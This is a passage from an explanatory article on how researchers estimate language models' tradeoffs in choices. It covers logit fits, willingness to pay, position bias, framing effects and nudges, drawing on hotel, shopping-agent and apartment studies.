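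Yan and colleagues count this sensitivity as another similarity with people, and data from British drivers give them some support. In *Understanding valuation of travel time changes*, Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley (2016) grouped about 12,000 of the drivers' choices by the price of time on offer. The estimated value of a minute was 2.89 pence where the offers were 1 or 2 pence, and 10.89 pence where they were above 10, even though mostly the same people answered in each group. The offers rose more than fivefold while the estimated value rose less than fourfold, so the drivers seem to have followed the prices less closely than GPT-4o did, although the two designs are too different for an exact comparison.

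Presenting each offer in a separate conversation avoids part of this problem, because the model never sees the range. When the model sees several prices together, the researcher should test at least two price ranges and report the results for each.

### One price for one change

Even a clean switching point applies only to the change the researcher tested. In the British data, drivers valued a minute at about 1 penny when the choice involved 3 minutes and at 7.6 pence when it involved 20. If models behave similarly, a rate of €11 to €12 per minute for a 20-minute saving would not reliably predict what the model would pay to save 5 minutes.

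The price also depends on the direction of the trade. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues estimated that drivers would pay about 1.3 pence a minute for a faster trip but wanted about 10 pence a minute to accept a slower one. *Cash or Comfort?* measured only the second kind of price, so we can't infer from its figures how much of a user's money the same models would spend to avoid a wait.

The method also prices only one attribute at a time. Raising B's rent doesn't measure the value of an extra room or a quieter street, so each would need its own series. The price of the commute might change if both apartments were larger. The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues varied several room features together and calculated the willingness to pay for each from a single fitted model.

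## Estimating many weights at once from a set of choices

Researchers can estimate the weights of several attributes without running a separate series of choices for each. They vary all the attributes together over a few hundred choices, then work out which weights best explain the answers. Most studies do this with a *logit model*, which is a statistical formula and not a type of language model.

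### From a weighted sum to a probability

The logit starts with the weighted sum. Suppose a model's weights are 0.02 per euro of rent and 0.12 per minute of commuting. The two apartments then score:

A: −(0.02 × 900) − (0.12 × 40) = −22.8  
B: −(0.02 × 1,000) − (0.12 × 20) = −22.4

The formula never captures everything that affects the choice, so the logit adds a random term to each score to represent the rest. B's score is 0.4 higher than A's, so B would be chosen every time without the random terms. A is chosen whenever its random term exceeds B's by more than 0.4.

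To turn this into a probability, we need to assume a shape for the random terms. The usual assumption is that they are independent and follow the Type I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Its main attraction is that the answer then has a short formula:

share choosing B = e^(score of B) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

In this example, the result is 60%. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option. The S-shaped curve used to find a switching point is the special case in which only the rent varies.

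If both weights were ten times as large, B would lead by 4 and win 98% of the time, but a minute would still be worth the same amount of rent. Comparing raw weights between two models can therefore be misleading.

In a real study the weights are unknown, and a computer searches for the ones that make the observed answers most probable. For each choice, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the logit gives to the option the model picked. The sum of these logarithms is the *log-likelihood*. In the example, a choice of B adds ln 0.60, or −0.51, while a choice of A adds ln 0.40, or −0.92. The best weights are those that bring the sum closest to zero. The search can estimate separate weights for rent and time because the two vary independently across the pairs.

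### Turning weights into money

Willingness to pay follows directly from the weights. Saving a minute adds 0.12 to the score and each extra euro subtracts 0.02, so the minute is worth 0.12 / 0.02 = €6 of monthly rent. In general:

willingness to pay = weight on the attribute / weight on price

Both weights here are absolute values, so the price weight has no minus sign. Noise scales both weights by the same factor, which cancels out in their ratio. This makes money a better unit than raw weights for comparing models.

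Dividing an attribute's weight by the price weight can give a small result either because the attribute's weight is small or because the price weight is large. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched pairs of headphones, one with the added sentence "Recommended by audio experts." They raised that product's price until a model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 19.8% and Claude Sonnet one of 1.6%. Claude's premium was small because it reacted strongly to price, not because it ignored the recommendation. At equal prices, all six models in the comparison chose the recommended product at least 75% of the time.

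Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, hardly responded to price. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%, and it kept choosing a product with a strong best-seller claim at more than double the price. When a model hardly responds to price, almost any attribute appears to be worth a very large amount to it. If the estimated effect of price is positive, so that the model seems to prefer higher prices, the ratio is meaningless.

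### When the fit is good, and when there is no fit at all

Researchers usually report the quality of a fit as a *pseudo-R²*:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the attributes / log-likelihood without them)

A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the attributes don't help predict the choices, and 1 means that the logit gives every observed choice a probability of 100%. For 240 choices between two options, coin-flipping has a log-likelihood of 240 × ln 0.5, or about −166. If the fitted weights bring it to −33, the pseudo-R² is 0.80, which is not the share of choices predicted correctly. At that value, the logit gives the chosen option a probability of about 87% on average (a geometric average, since the probabilities multiply).

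A fit can also fail because the choices are too predictable, a problem statisticians call *perfect separation*. Suppose a model always takes the cheaper of two hotel rooms. With a price weight of 0.01 per dollar, the logit gives a room that is $400 cheaper a 98% chance of being chosen. With 0.02 the chance is 99.97%, and each further increase in the weight improves the fit slightly. No weight is best, so the software either stops with an error or returns an arbitrary large number.

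A model that looks at only one attribute can cause this failure, but so can a model that applies a weighted sum of seven attributes without any noise. The second model's choices would restrict the exchange rates to a range, as a clean switching point does, but not to a single value. The researcher has to look at the choices themselves to find out what rule the model is applying so consistently.

### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

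The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues applies all of this to three models. Its rooms differ in seven attributes: the view, the floor, access to the hotel club, the contents of the free minibar, a guest smartphone, the cancellation policy and the price, which runs from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers paired the 480 possible rooms at random into 240 choices, using each room once. Each model answered all 240 at temperature zero, then again with the order of the two rooms in each pair swapped.

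The study gives its weights in standardized form. Each weight describes the effect of one standard deviation of the attribute, a typical amount of variation, instead of one dollar or one floor. Dividing one standardized weight by another doesn't give a price, so the conversion takes an extra step. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the standardized weight is 3.09 on a harbour view and −13.25 on price. Half the rooms have the harbour view, which gives the view (coded as 0 or 1) a standard deviation of 0.5. The five prices are equally common and have a standard deviation of about HK$566. So:

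weight on the view = 3.09 / 0.5 = 6.18  
weight per Hong Kong dollar = 13.25 / 566 = 0.0234  
willingness to pay = 6.18 / 0.0234 = HK$264

The guests in the 2015 survey by Masiero, Heo and Pan were willing to pay HK$771 for the same view. These are all the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, with the original order first and the swapped order second:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Hotel guests |
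|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

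All three models put a much higher price on club access than the guests did, and a lower price on the view. The exact figures are less reliable, because swapping the rooms cut Llama's price for the view by more than half and tripled GPT-4o's, though it hardly changed Gemini's. Llama's first figure for club access also exceeds the largest price gap in the experiment, HK$1,600, so no pair tested it directly.

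The pseudo-R², averaged over the two orders, was 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. Part of the difference comes from position bias. The fit includes a constant for the room listed second, which the same conversion expresses in money. For Llama, being listed first was worth roughly HK$960 in the first run and HK$660 in the second. For Gemini, it was worth HK$100 to HK$150. GPT-4o slightly favored the room listed second.

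The high price of club access is due largely to its long description. Shortening it roughly halved Llama's estimate and had a similar effect on the other two models. Reusens and colleagues also lengthened the description of the view, adding boats that belong to very famous people and beautiful sunsets over the water. This nearly doubled the price of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Other changes mattered less. Showing prices in US dollars or raising the temperature to 0.7 left most of the estimates in the same range, and Gemini's also stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the rooms or paired them differently. Llama's estimates were the least stable throughout, and rewording made some of them negative.

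Results from four smaller models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku) were considered too poor to report. Their pseudo-R² values were very low, the models strongly tended to pick the first room, and some had a positive weight on price. Willingness to pay estimated from such a model's choices would still look normal, so position bias and the sign of the price weight must be checked before weights are converted into money.

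### Telling the model about the guest

An assistant that books hotels would often know something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues repeated the 240 choices after telling the models what the guest had chosen before, who the guest was, or both.

Three earlier bookings in which the guest took the more expensive room raised the estimated price of club access to 6.4 times its original value for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and about 10 times for Gemini. Three bookings of the cheaper room lowered it in all three models. A single cheap booking had a less reliable effect. One constructed with a clear contrast between the rooms lowered every estimate for Llama and Gemini but raised all of GPT-4o's except the one for the minibar. A single example is ambiguous, since the guest might have been saving money or might have liked something else about the cheaper room.

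One persona was a student traveling "as budget-friendly as possible". With this persona, Gemini's choices followed price so strictly that the fit failed through perfect separation, which suggests that Gemini was following a simple rule. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheapest room in over 95% of the choices. Their fits still worked, but some results were odd. Llama's estimated willingness to pay for club access was −HK$190, which implies that it would pay to avoid the club. Perhaps Llama treated the club as an extravagance for a student even when it cost nothing extra.

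The other guest was on a business trip, and the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The estimated value of club access was now HK$9,746 a night for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, compared with HK$513 for the business travelers in the survey. It was reasonable for the models to give price less weight, since the guest wasn't paying. Gemini's figure means only that its price weight was close to zero. Adding three earlier expensive bookings changed the sign of that weight, so Gemini appeared to prefer higher prices.

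Adding cheap bookings to the student persona had a more useful effect on Llama, whose estimates became positive again, at HK$582 for the view and HK$181 for the club. GPT-4o, given the same information, still had negative values for a higher floor and a better minibar. So more information about a user can make a model's tradeoffs more sensible or more extreme, and it is hard to predict which without testing.

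### Eight products on a page

Shopping pages show more than two options, with badges and a layout that may also affect the choice. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES to measure these effects together. The model sees a screenshot with two rows of four products and has to choose one product for a typical person. The shop has eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with listings from Amazon.

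The researchers began with dominance tests. All eight products were identical, except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. These are the percentages of trials in which the model failed to choose it:

| Model | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
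| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Random picking would fail 87.5% of the time. Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating about four times as often as the version before it. In their explanations, the models sometimes treated all the products as identical. In other explanations, they noticed the better offer but rejected it, for example because the low price might be an error or another product had the "standard" price.

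For the main experiment, the researchers created 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, randomly changed each one's price, rating and number of reviews, and randomly assigned three kinds of badge: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only a few were left. The randomization kept badges from going mainly to products that were better anyway.

Their logit gives each product a constant of its own, which absorbs the brand, the picture and everything else that stayed the same. Price enters as a logarithm, so that a 10% increase counts equally for toothpaste and for a washing machine. The main weights were:

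| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| One rating point | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Logarithm of the number of reviews | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

With price as a logarithm, the exchange rate is a percentage. For Claude Sonnet 4, a rating 0.1 higher adds 0.1 × 4.913 = 0.491 to a product's score. Multiplying the price by some factor subtracts 1.623 times the logarithm of that factor. The two cancel when

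logarithm of the factor = 0.491 / 1.623 = 0.303

and the factor is then e^0.303, or about 1.35. The seller could raise a $20 price to about $27 without losing any of Claude's choices. For GPT-4.1 the increase is 67% and for Gemini 28%.

These percentages compound. For Claude, a rating half a point higher would offset a rise in price to about 4.5 times the original, rather than an increase of five times 35%. The experiment provides little evidence about such large increases, because only about 1% of its random price changes more than doubled a product's price. The same caution applies to the largest reported effects, such as the 138% price increase that an "Overall Pick" badge would offset for Gemini.

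The product constants weren't entirely fixed either. When Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's title using only its real features, that product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one mousepad gained almost 22 points with GPT-4.1.

### Position, instructions and updates

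The position weights can be converted into the share of choices each position would get if all eight products were identical. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the bottom-right product 4.5% of the time and the second product in the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time. Gemini would most often pick the third product in the top row, so no single position is best for every agent.

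In a repeat of the experiment with a plain list of product data, Claude's odds of picking a product were still 7.5 times as high in first place as in last, so the screenshot's layout doesn't fully explain the effect of position. Claude's weight on ratings rose from 4.9 to 9.7, but its weight on price rose too, so the price increase that offsets 0.1 rating points went only from 35% to 46%. For GPT-4.1, it went from 67% to 62%. Comparing the raw weights alone would have greatly exaggerated the change in this tradeoff.

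The instruction to ignore position lowered Claude's top-row weight only from 1.25 to 1.04. Telling the models about the user's priorities had a much larger effect. When the prompt also said the user was price sensitive, Claude's weight on price more than tripled and GPT-4.1's rose almost sixfold. The price increase that offsets a 0.1-point higher rating fell from about 32% to 4% for Claude and from 64% to 5% for GPT-4.1. (The starting values differ slightly from those above because the researchers reran the experiment.) The "Overall Pick" badge no longer affected either model's choices, but both still favored the top row.

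Weights can also change when a provider updates a model. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favored the bottom row, while the official release clearly favored the top. One fitness watch's share of choices fell by 25 percentage points, though no product had changed. Even without a new release, the official version's top-row weight rose from 0.34 in early August 2025 to 0.66 in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift over the same weeks.

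### Newer estimates

The ACES figures describe 2025 models tested without reasoning, which most agents now use. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and the effects run in the same directions as in ACES. These models prefer cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, favor products the platform endorses, penalize those marked "Sponsored", and differ from one another in which positions they favor. The poster gives no weights, so it can't confirm the 35% figure.

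Reasoning probably weakens the position effects. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. An agent's settings may therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used a simpler calculation on choices among five hotels. Since they randomized every attribute, they could compare how often models recommended hotels with and without a given feature. This difference, called the *average marginal component effect*, doesn't require a weighted sum. Across twelve models, a top guest rating raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. An eco-certificate added 11.6 points. Visible management replies to reviews, which hotels are often advised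 to write, added 0.1 points. First place in the list was worth about $12 a night on average, but one model's preference for it was around ten times as strong. The study is from June 2026, but many of its models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are older than those in ACES.

For current models, the bookings Kireyev collected from 28 of them are the better source. They also made it possible to estimate the shape of the response to price, which ACES assumed was logarithmic.

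### What the fit assumes

Both the hotel study and ACES assume that attributes add up, so a harbour view is worth the same in a cheap room as in an expensive one. Suppose a model's choices imply that a shorter commute is worth €160 for a large apartment and €40 for a small one. With equal numbers of both, the logit would estimate about €100, which is off by about €60 for every apartment. Researchers can test for this by adding an *interaction*, an extra weight that applies only when two features occur together. But seven attributes form 21 pairs, and 240 choices are few for estimating 21 extra weights.

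Some evidence suggests that the effects of short sales messages roughly add up. Buecheler and colleagues tested GPT-4o on products with every combination of a popularity claim, an expert recommendation and a scarcity notice, and detected no interaction between them. With only six product pairs, they could not rule out moderate interactions.

The logit also implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the list, because the other options' scores cancel out of the ratio. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju found a model for which this doesn't hold in their experiment with irrelevant labels.

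The method also assumes that the weights and the amount of noise stay the same from one choice to the next. The two parts of ACES allow a rough check. Claude Sonnet 4's fitted weights predict that a product rated 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical rivals will win about 19% of the time, but in the dominance test it won 71% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the prediction is 25% and the result was 85%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash they are 20% and 100%. The models were far more decisive when the products differed in only one respect. There may be less noise because such products are easier to compare, or the models may switch to a different way of choosing. Either way, the weights fitted on the full page don't accurately predict choices on the simpler one.

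Even an excellent fit doesn't establish that a model computes a weighted sum. Suppose a renter never pays more than €1,100 and otherwise takes the shorter commute. Apartment A costs €900 and has a 40-minute commute, while B has a 20-minute commute. The renter accepts B at €1,000 and €1,050 and refuses it at €1,150 and €1,200. A weighted sum in which the 20 minutes saved are worth €200 fits all four answers perfectly. But if A's rent rises to €1,050 and B is offered at €1,150, the weighted sum predicts B, since the gap is only €100, while the renter takes A because B is over the limit.

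A poor fit is just as ambiguous. Reusens and colleagues point out that, at temperature zero, the logit's random term reflects variation across the choices that the formula doesn't capture. It can't be mainly randomness in the model's answers. Llama's 0.63 could therefore come from erratic choices or from a consistent habit that the seven attributes don't describe.

The hotel study also measured its fit on the same 240 choices it used to estimate the weights, because its aim was to explain those choices rather than predict new ones. Predicting new choices is a harder test, and some of the new pairs should be unlike the old ones. In the renter's case, more pairs with A at €900 would only have confirmed the wrong formula.

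## Testing whether the weights survive a change of framing

A set of weights summarizes the choices a model made between apartments described one way. The same apartments can be described differently, which researchers call *framing*. If the weights change with the description, they won't predict what the model chooses when another user words the question differently.

A frame can shift the model's overall leaning toward one option, as might happen if a website preselects B at random. It can also change a weight. For example, rent may count for more if the difference is stated as €1,200 a year instead of €100 a month. Finally, a frame can add information. A user who mentions a new baby gives a reason to value time at home, and a good assistant should respond to that. A change in leaning or weights is therefore clearly inconsistent only if the frame adds no information about the user or the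 options.

### Separating a shift in leaning from a change of weight

Take again the weights of 0.02 per euro and 0.12 per minute, which give B a 60% share. Suppose that share rises to 80% under a new introduction. The frame may have added 1 to B's score regardless of the numbers, or it may have raised the weight on time to 0.17. One pair of apartments can't tell these explanations apart, but several pairs can. These are the shares choosing the nearer apartment:

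| Extra rent and time saved | Without the frame | Leaning shifted by 1 | Weight on time raised to 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50, 10 minutes | 55% | 77% | 67% |
| €100, 20 minutes | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| €200, 40 minutes | 69% | 86% | 94% |

A shift in leaning adds the same amount to the log-odds of every pair, while a heavier weight on time matters more when more time is at stake. To estimate both, a researcher asks about each pair with and without the frame and fits one equation to all the answers:

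log-odds of B = a + b × frame + c × minutes saved − d × extra rent + e × frame × minutes saved − f × frame × extra rent

Here "frame" is 1 for answers given with the frame and 0 for the others. b is the shift in leaning, and the *interaction terms*, e and f, are the changes in the weights on time and rent. In the table, b is 1 in the third column and e is 0.05 in the last.

A shift in leaning can also be expressed in euros. Adding 1 to B's score offsets 1 / 0.02 = €50 of monthly rent, however many minutes B saves. A researcher who measured only the switching point for a 20-minute saving would see it rise from €120 to €170 of extra rent and might wrongly conclude that the model now values each minute more.

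Interaction terms can mislead too, because both weights grow when a frame only makes the model more decisive. The researcher should therefore also check whether the exchange rate between the attributes, which is the ratio of their weights, has changed.

### The same fact in different words

The cleanest test uses what psychologists call *attribute framing*, stating one fact in two ways. In their standard example, people tend to judge ground beef more favorably when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". *Extending decision making competence to special populations* uses beef that is 85% lean, presents the two versions in separate sessions, and measures the effect as the difference in average ratings on a six-point scale. For a language model, starting a new conversation is enough to separate the versions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024)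 similarly gives models a percentage in one version and its complement in the other, and asks for a rating on a seven-point scale.

Ratings at one percentage can reveal a shift in leaning, but the researcher has to vary the percentage as well as the framing to find out whether a weight has changed. There is some reason to expect a change, because two train lines that run on time 95% and 90% of the time sound almost equally good, while describing them as late 5% and 10% of the time makes it clear that one is late twice as often as the other.

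In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 invented situations, such as whether to start a treatment or make an investment. The prompt gave either the chance of success, which was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or the equivalent chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Their advice differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it changed from yes to no or the reverse in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the wording stressed failure.

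The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. Stressing failure raised the rating by 0.54 points on average when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. The wording and the probability therefore interacted, with ratings varying more with the chance of success under the failure wording. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the prompt didn't explain what each number on the scale meant.

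Some answers would change even without a new frame. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a subset of the prompts with three models, answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, and answers to different wordings in 34.3%. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used neutral paraphrases as a stricter baseline. In three small, older models, descriptions that emphasized particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. More vivid wording changed 9% to 17%, no more than the paraphrases did. Without that baseline, vividness would have looked like a framing effect. Some of the other frames arguably changed the facts, though, such as one that replaced "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate".

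Stating both probabilities every time was the most effective remedy that Zhang and colleagues tried. It cut the share of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a question was simply repeated. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8%.

Whether reasoning helps is less clear. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording when choosing between a safe option and a gamble, according to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026). But GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its advice in 33.4% of the cases in the study by Zhang and colleagues, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22.8%). The "uncertain" option may explain the disagreement, because a small shift can move an answer into or out of that category without reversing a choice.

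Extra information did not reliably reduce the effect of framing on models that answer directly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* let six such models open up to four of seven information cards before choosing. The gap between the gain and loss wordings fell to within 10 percentage points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. In ten, the wording still clearly swayed the model's choice.

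A change of framing can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the decision model Jev chose a sure outcome over a gamble in all 1,000 runs of one task, whether the prompt described gains or losses. The loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave the gamble by about 11 points. People usually become more willing to gamble when the outcomes are losses. Jev's probabilities moved in that direction only in the original version of the problem, so it may have learned the published result.

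### A treat or a practical purchase

Attribute framing rewords the options, but Sun and colleagues kept the options the same and changed the occasion. They were testing a theory of human choice by Bordalo, Gennaioli, Lanzani and Shleifer, and Shleifer also worked on the test. In the theory, a shopper first classifies the purchase, and classifying it as a treat shifts weight from price to quality, as with the jam in the organic farm store. The theory therefore predicts a change in weights as well as more premium choices.

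The researchers used five versions of each of 100 products, from dish soap to chef's knives, with increasing price and quality. Pairing neighboring versions gave 400 choices between a standard and a premium product, each presented in both orders. The researchers told each model only that the user needed the product, or added one of ten cues, five suggesting a treat and five a practical purchase. In one matched pair of cues, the user had finished a demanding project and felt that the purchase was "a reasonable treat", or was "just making a practical choice". In another, the user was paying with a birthday gift card or from a checking account and could keep whatever was left. The researchers repeated the choices with ten premium prices and five levels of premium quality, bringing the total to about 140,000 for each model.

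All twelve models chose the premium product more often with the treat cues than with the practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The "reasonable treat" cue had the largest effect, a 248% increase over its practical counterpart, and the gift card had the smallest, at 36%. The models already leaned toward premium products by default, so most of the gap came from the practical cues. With no cue, the share of premium choices was 2.8 times closer to the share with treat cues than to the share with practical ones.

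To see whether the weights had changed, Sun and colleagues fitted an interaction regression to the price changes and another to the quality changes. They could do this for the ten models that reported probabilities, which gave 50 combinations of model and cue type. In 26% of them, the treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts. In 12%, both changes were the opposite of the prediction, and in 62% only one went as predicted. If the direction of each change were random, the expected figures would be 25%, 25% and 50%, so the full predicted pattern appeared about as often as it would by chance.

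Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality with either kind of cue, so the models were not choosing erratically. Doubling the ratio of premium to standard price lowered premium choices by an average of 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44.

The 62% in the middle are harder to interpret. According to the theory, shoppers will pay more for better quality when the purchase is a treat. This exchange rate between price and quality can rise even when the model becomes more sensitive to both, as Qwen 3 32B did when the user was thinking about the experience of using the product. The same model became less sensitive to both when the user was curious and considering an upgrade. Such shifts may partly reflect a change in how decisive the model is. The 26% is a fair count of the full pattern, but it may understate how often the exchange rate moved in the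 predicted direction.

The results don't fit a constant shift in leaning well either. In the seven models used for this test, a cue changed the log-odds most when the model had no clear favorite without it. Earlier questions also affected choices. On a shopping question without a cue, models chose the premium option 49% of the time after eight questions about practical purchases and 74% of the time after eight about treats. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models classify the purchase first, although they acknowledge that other theories could lead to the same predictions.

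Larger models were not consistently less affected by the cues. The two largest Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as strongly as Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both running with medium reasoning, responded more than Qwen 3 32B on average. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen models didn't reduce the cues' effect on choices, and it increased the effect for two of the four. Reasoning produced the predicted change in both sensitivities in all four models, but only for the cue that was nearly an instruction about which attributes to consider.

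No people answered these questions. The researchers took the human pattern from the theory and from earlier experiments with other materials, so nobody knows how often people would show both changes with these products and cues, and the rate could be well below 100%.

### Nudges in a task with a right answer

Nobody can say exactly how much a treat should affect the choice of a knife. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) avoids this problem with a game whose rules set the weights. The game comes from an experiment on people by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths. A table lists several baskets and the value of each kind of prize, but hides how many of each prize a basket contains. The agent can reveal these numbers, usually losing 2 points for each, and then picks a basket. If prizes A and B are worth 19 and 11 points, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 8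 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points, minus the points lost revealing numbers. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

The researchers added *nudges*, cues that steer a choice without removing any option, and compared 14 models with the people in the original experiment. One nudge was a default that let the person or model accept the basket with the most prizes, whatever their value. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the nudge and 88% of the time with it. Several models, including GPT-4o, o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, chose it 99% or 100% of the time when it was the default. Accepting the default worked well in this experiment, where nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points with it and people earned 175.

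Another nudge recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number for free. People took the recommended basket 35% of the time when the suggestion came at the start and 25% when it came after they had made a provisional choice. Eight models followed early suggestions significantly more often than people. Many models followed late ones 42% to 77% of the time, but o3 Mini followed them only 7% of the time. The timing doesn't change what a basket is worth. Most models earned 137 to 166 points with suggestions, compared with 171 to 174 for people. Some models also did worse than people when there were no suggestions, so the nudge doesn't account for the whole gap.

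A third nudge let participants look up one kind of prize for 1 point instead of 3. When that prize was not the most valuable, people still started with it 57% of the time, and eight models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Using fewer points is a real advantage as well as a cue, so it is hard to determine how often participants should start with that prize.

The agents also looked up different information than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo often chose a basket without revealing anything, GPT-4o Mini paid to uncover entire rows or columns, and others favored the leftmost baskets. These habits matter for measuring weights because an attribute can't influence a choice if the agent never looks it up. Providing useful numbers at the start helped most models. GPT-5 earned 172 points when it started with six randomly revealed numbers and 180 when a model of human search had selected three of the six.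 GPT-4o Mini earned between 130 and 138 points regardless.

Asking the models to think step by step, or showing them 12 games played by people, did little to reduce their response to nudges. More capable reasoning models did better. For o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Cherep and colleagues found no significant difference from people on defaults, suggestions or discounted prizes. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, but with medium reasoning it accepted the default less often than people did. In the default task, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium over 100 times as much. More reasoning didn't always help, since it made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to start with a poorly chosen discounted prize.

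Reasoning helped here but not with the treat cues, probably because this game has an answer to work out. An agent that calculates the value of each basket doesn't need the suggestion, whereas one choosing a knife for a stranger still has to guess what the stranger wants, however long it reasons.

The game is much simpler than a shop. Cherep said in Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026) that the effect might look different in real-world settings. However, Cherep and colleagues also found nudge effects in their simulated web shop.

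### Stating the effect of a sentence in money

Choice rates can't separate strong cues from one another once the model follows nearly all of them. Buecheler and colleagues got around this with the method described earlier, raising a product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for six different conditions, but the premiums it accepted ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. These are some of its premiums, in percent of the price:

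| Sentence added to one product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Recommended by experts on the product | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Has a printed serial number | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the other product has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3 | over 26 |
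| Chosen by 25% of shoppers, when the other product has 1 in 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two rows test attribute framing, because both products have the same record. GPT-4o showed no preference between a percentage and a fraction, but its choices implied a premium of about $29 on $130 headphones for the version that mentioned keeping instead of returning. The premium for the same wording was zero for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and 9.3% for Claude Haiku. Each figure is based on six pairs of products, so the percentages are rough.

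If a sentence only shifts the leaning, its premium is that shift divided by the weight on price, like the €50 in the apartment example. But the price weight also seemed to depend on the sentence. Each percentage point of extra price lowered the log-odds of GPT-4o choosing a product by about 1.1 without any cue, about 0.3 with the claim about 10,000 customers, and about 0.1 with the keep-or-return wording. Some of this drop may come from combining products with different switching points. Still, it helps explain an odd result. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the "keep" product only 72% of the time and the low-stock product 95% of the time, yet a small price increase was enough to make it switch away from the low-stock one.

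### When the frame is information

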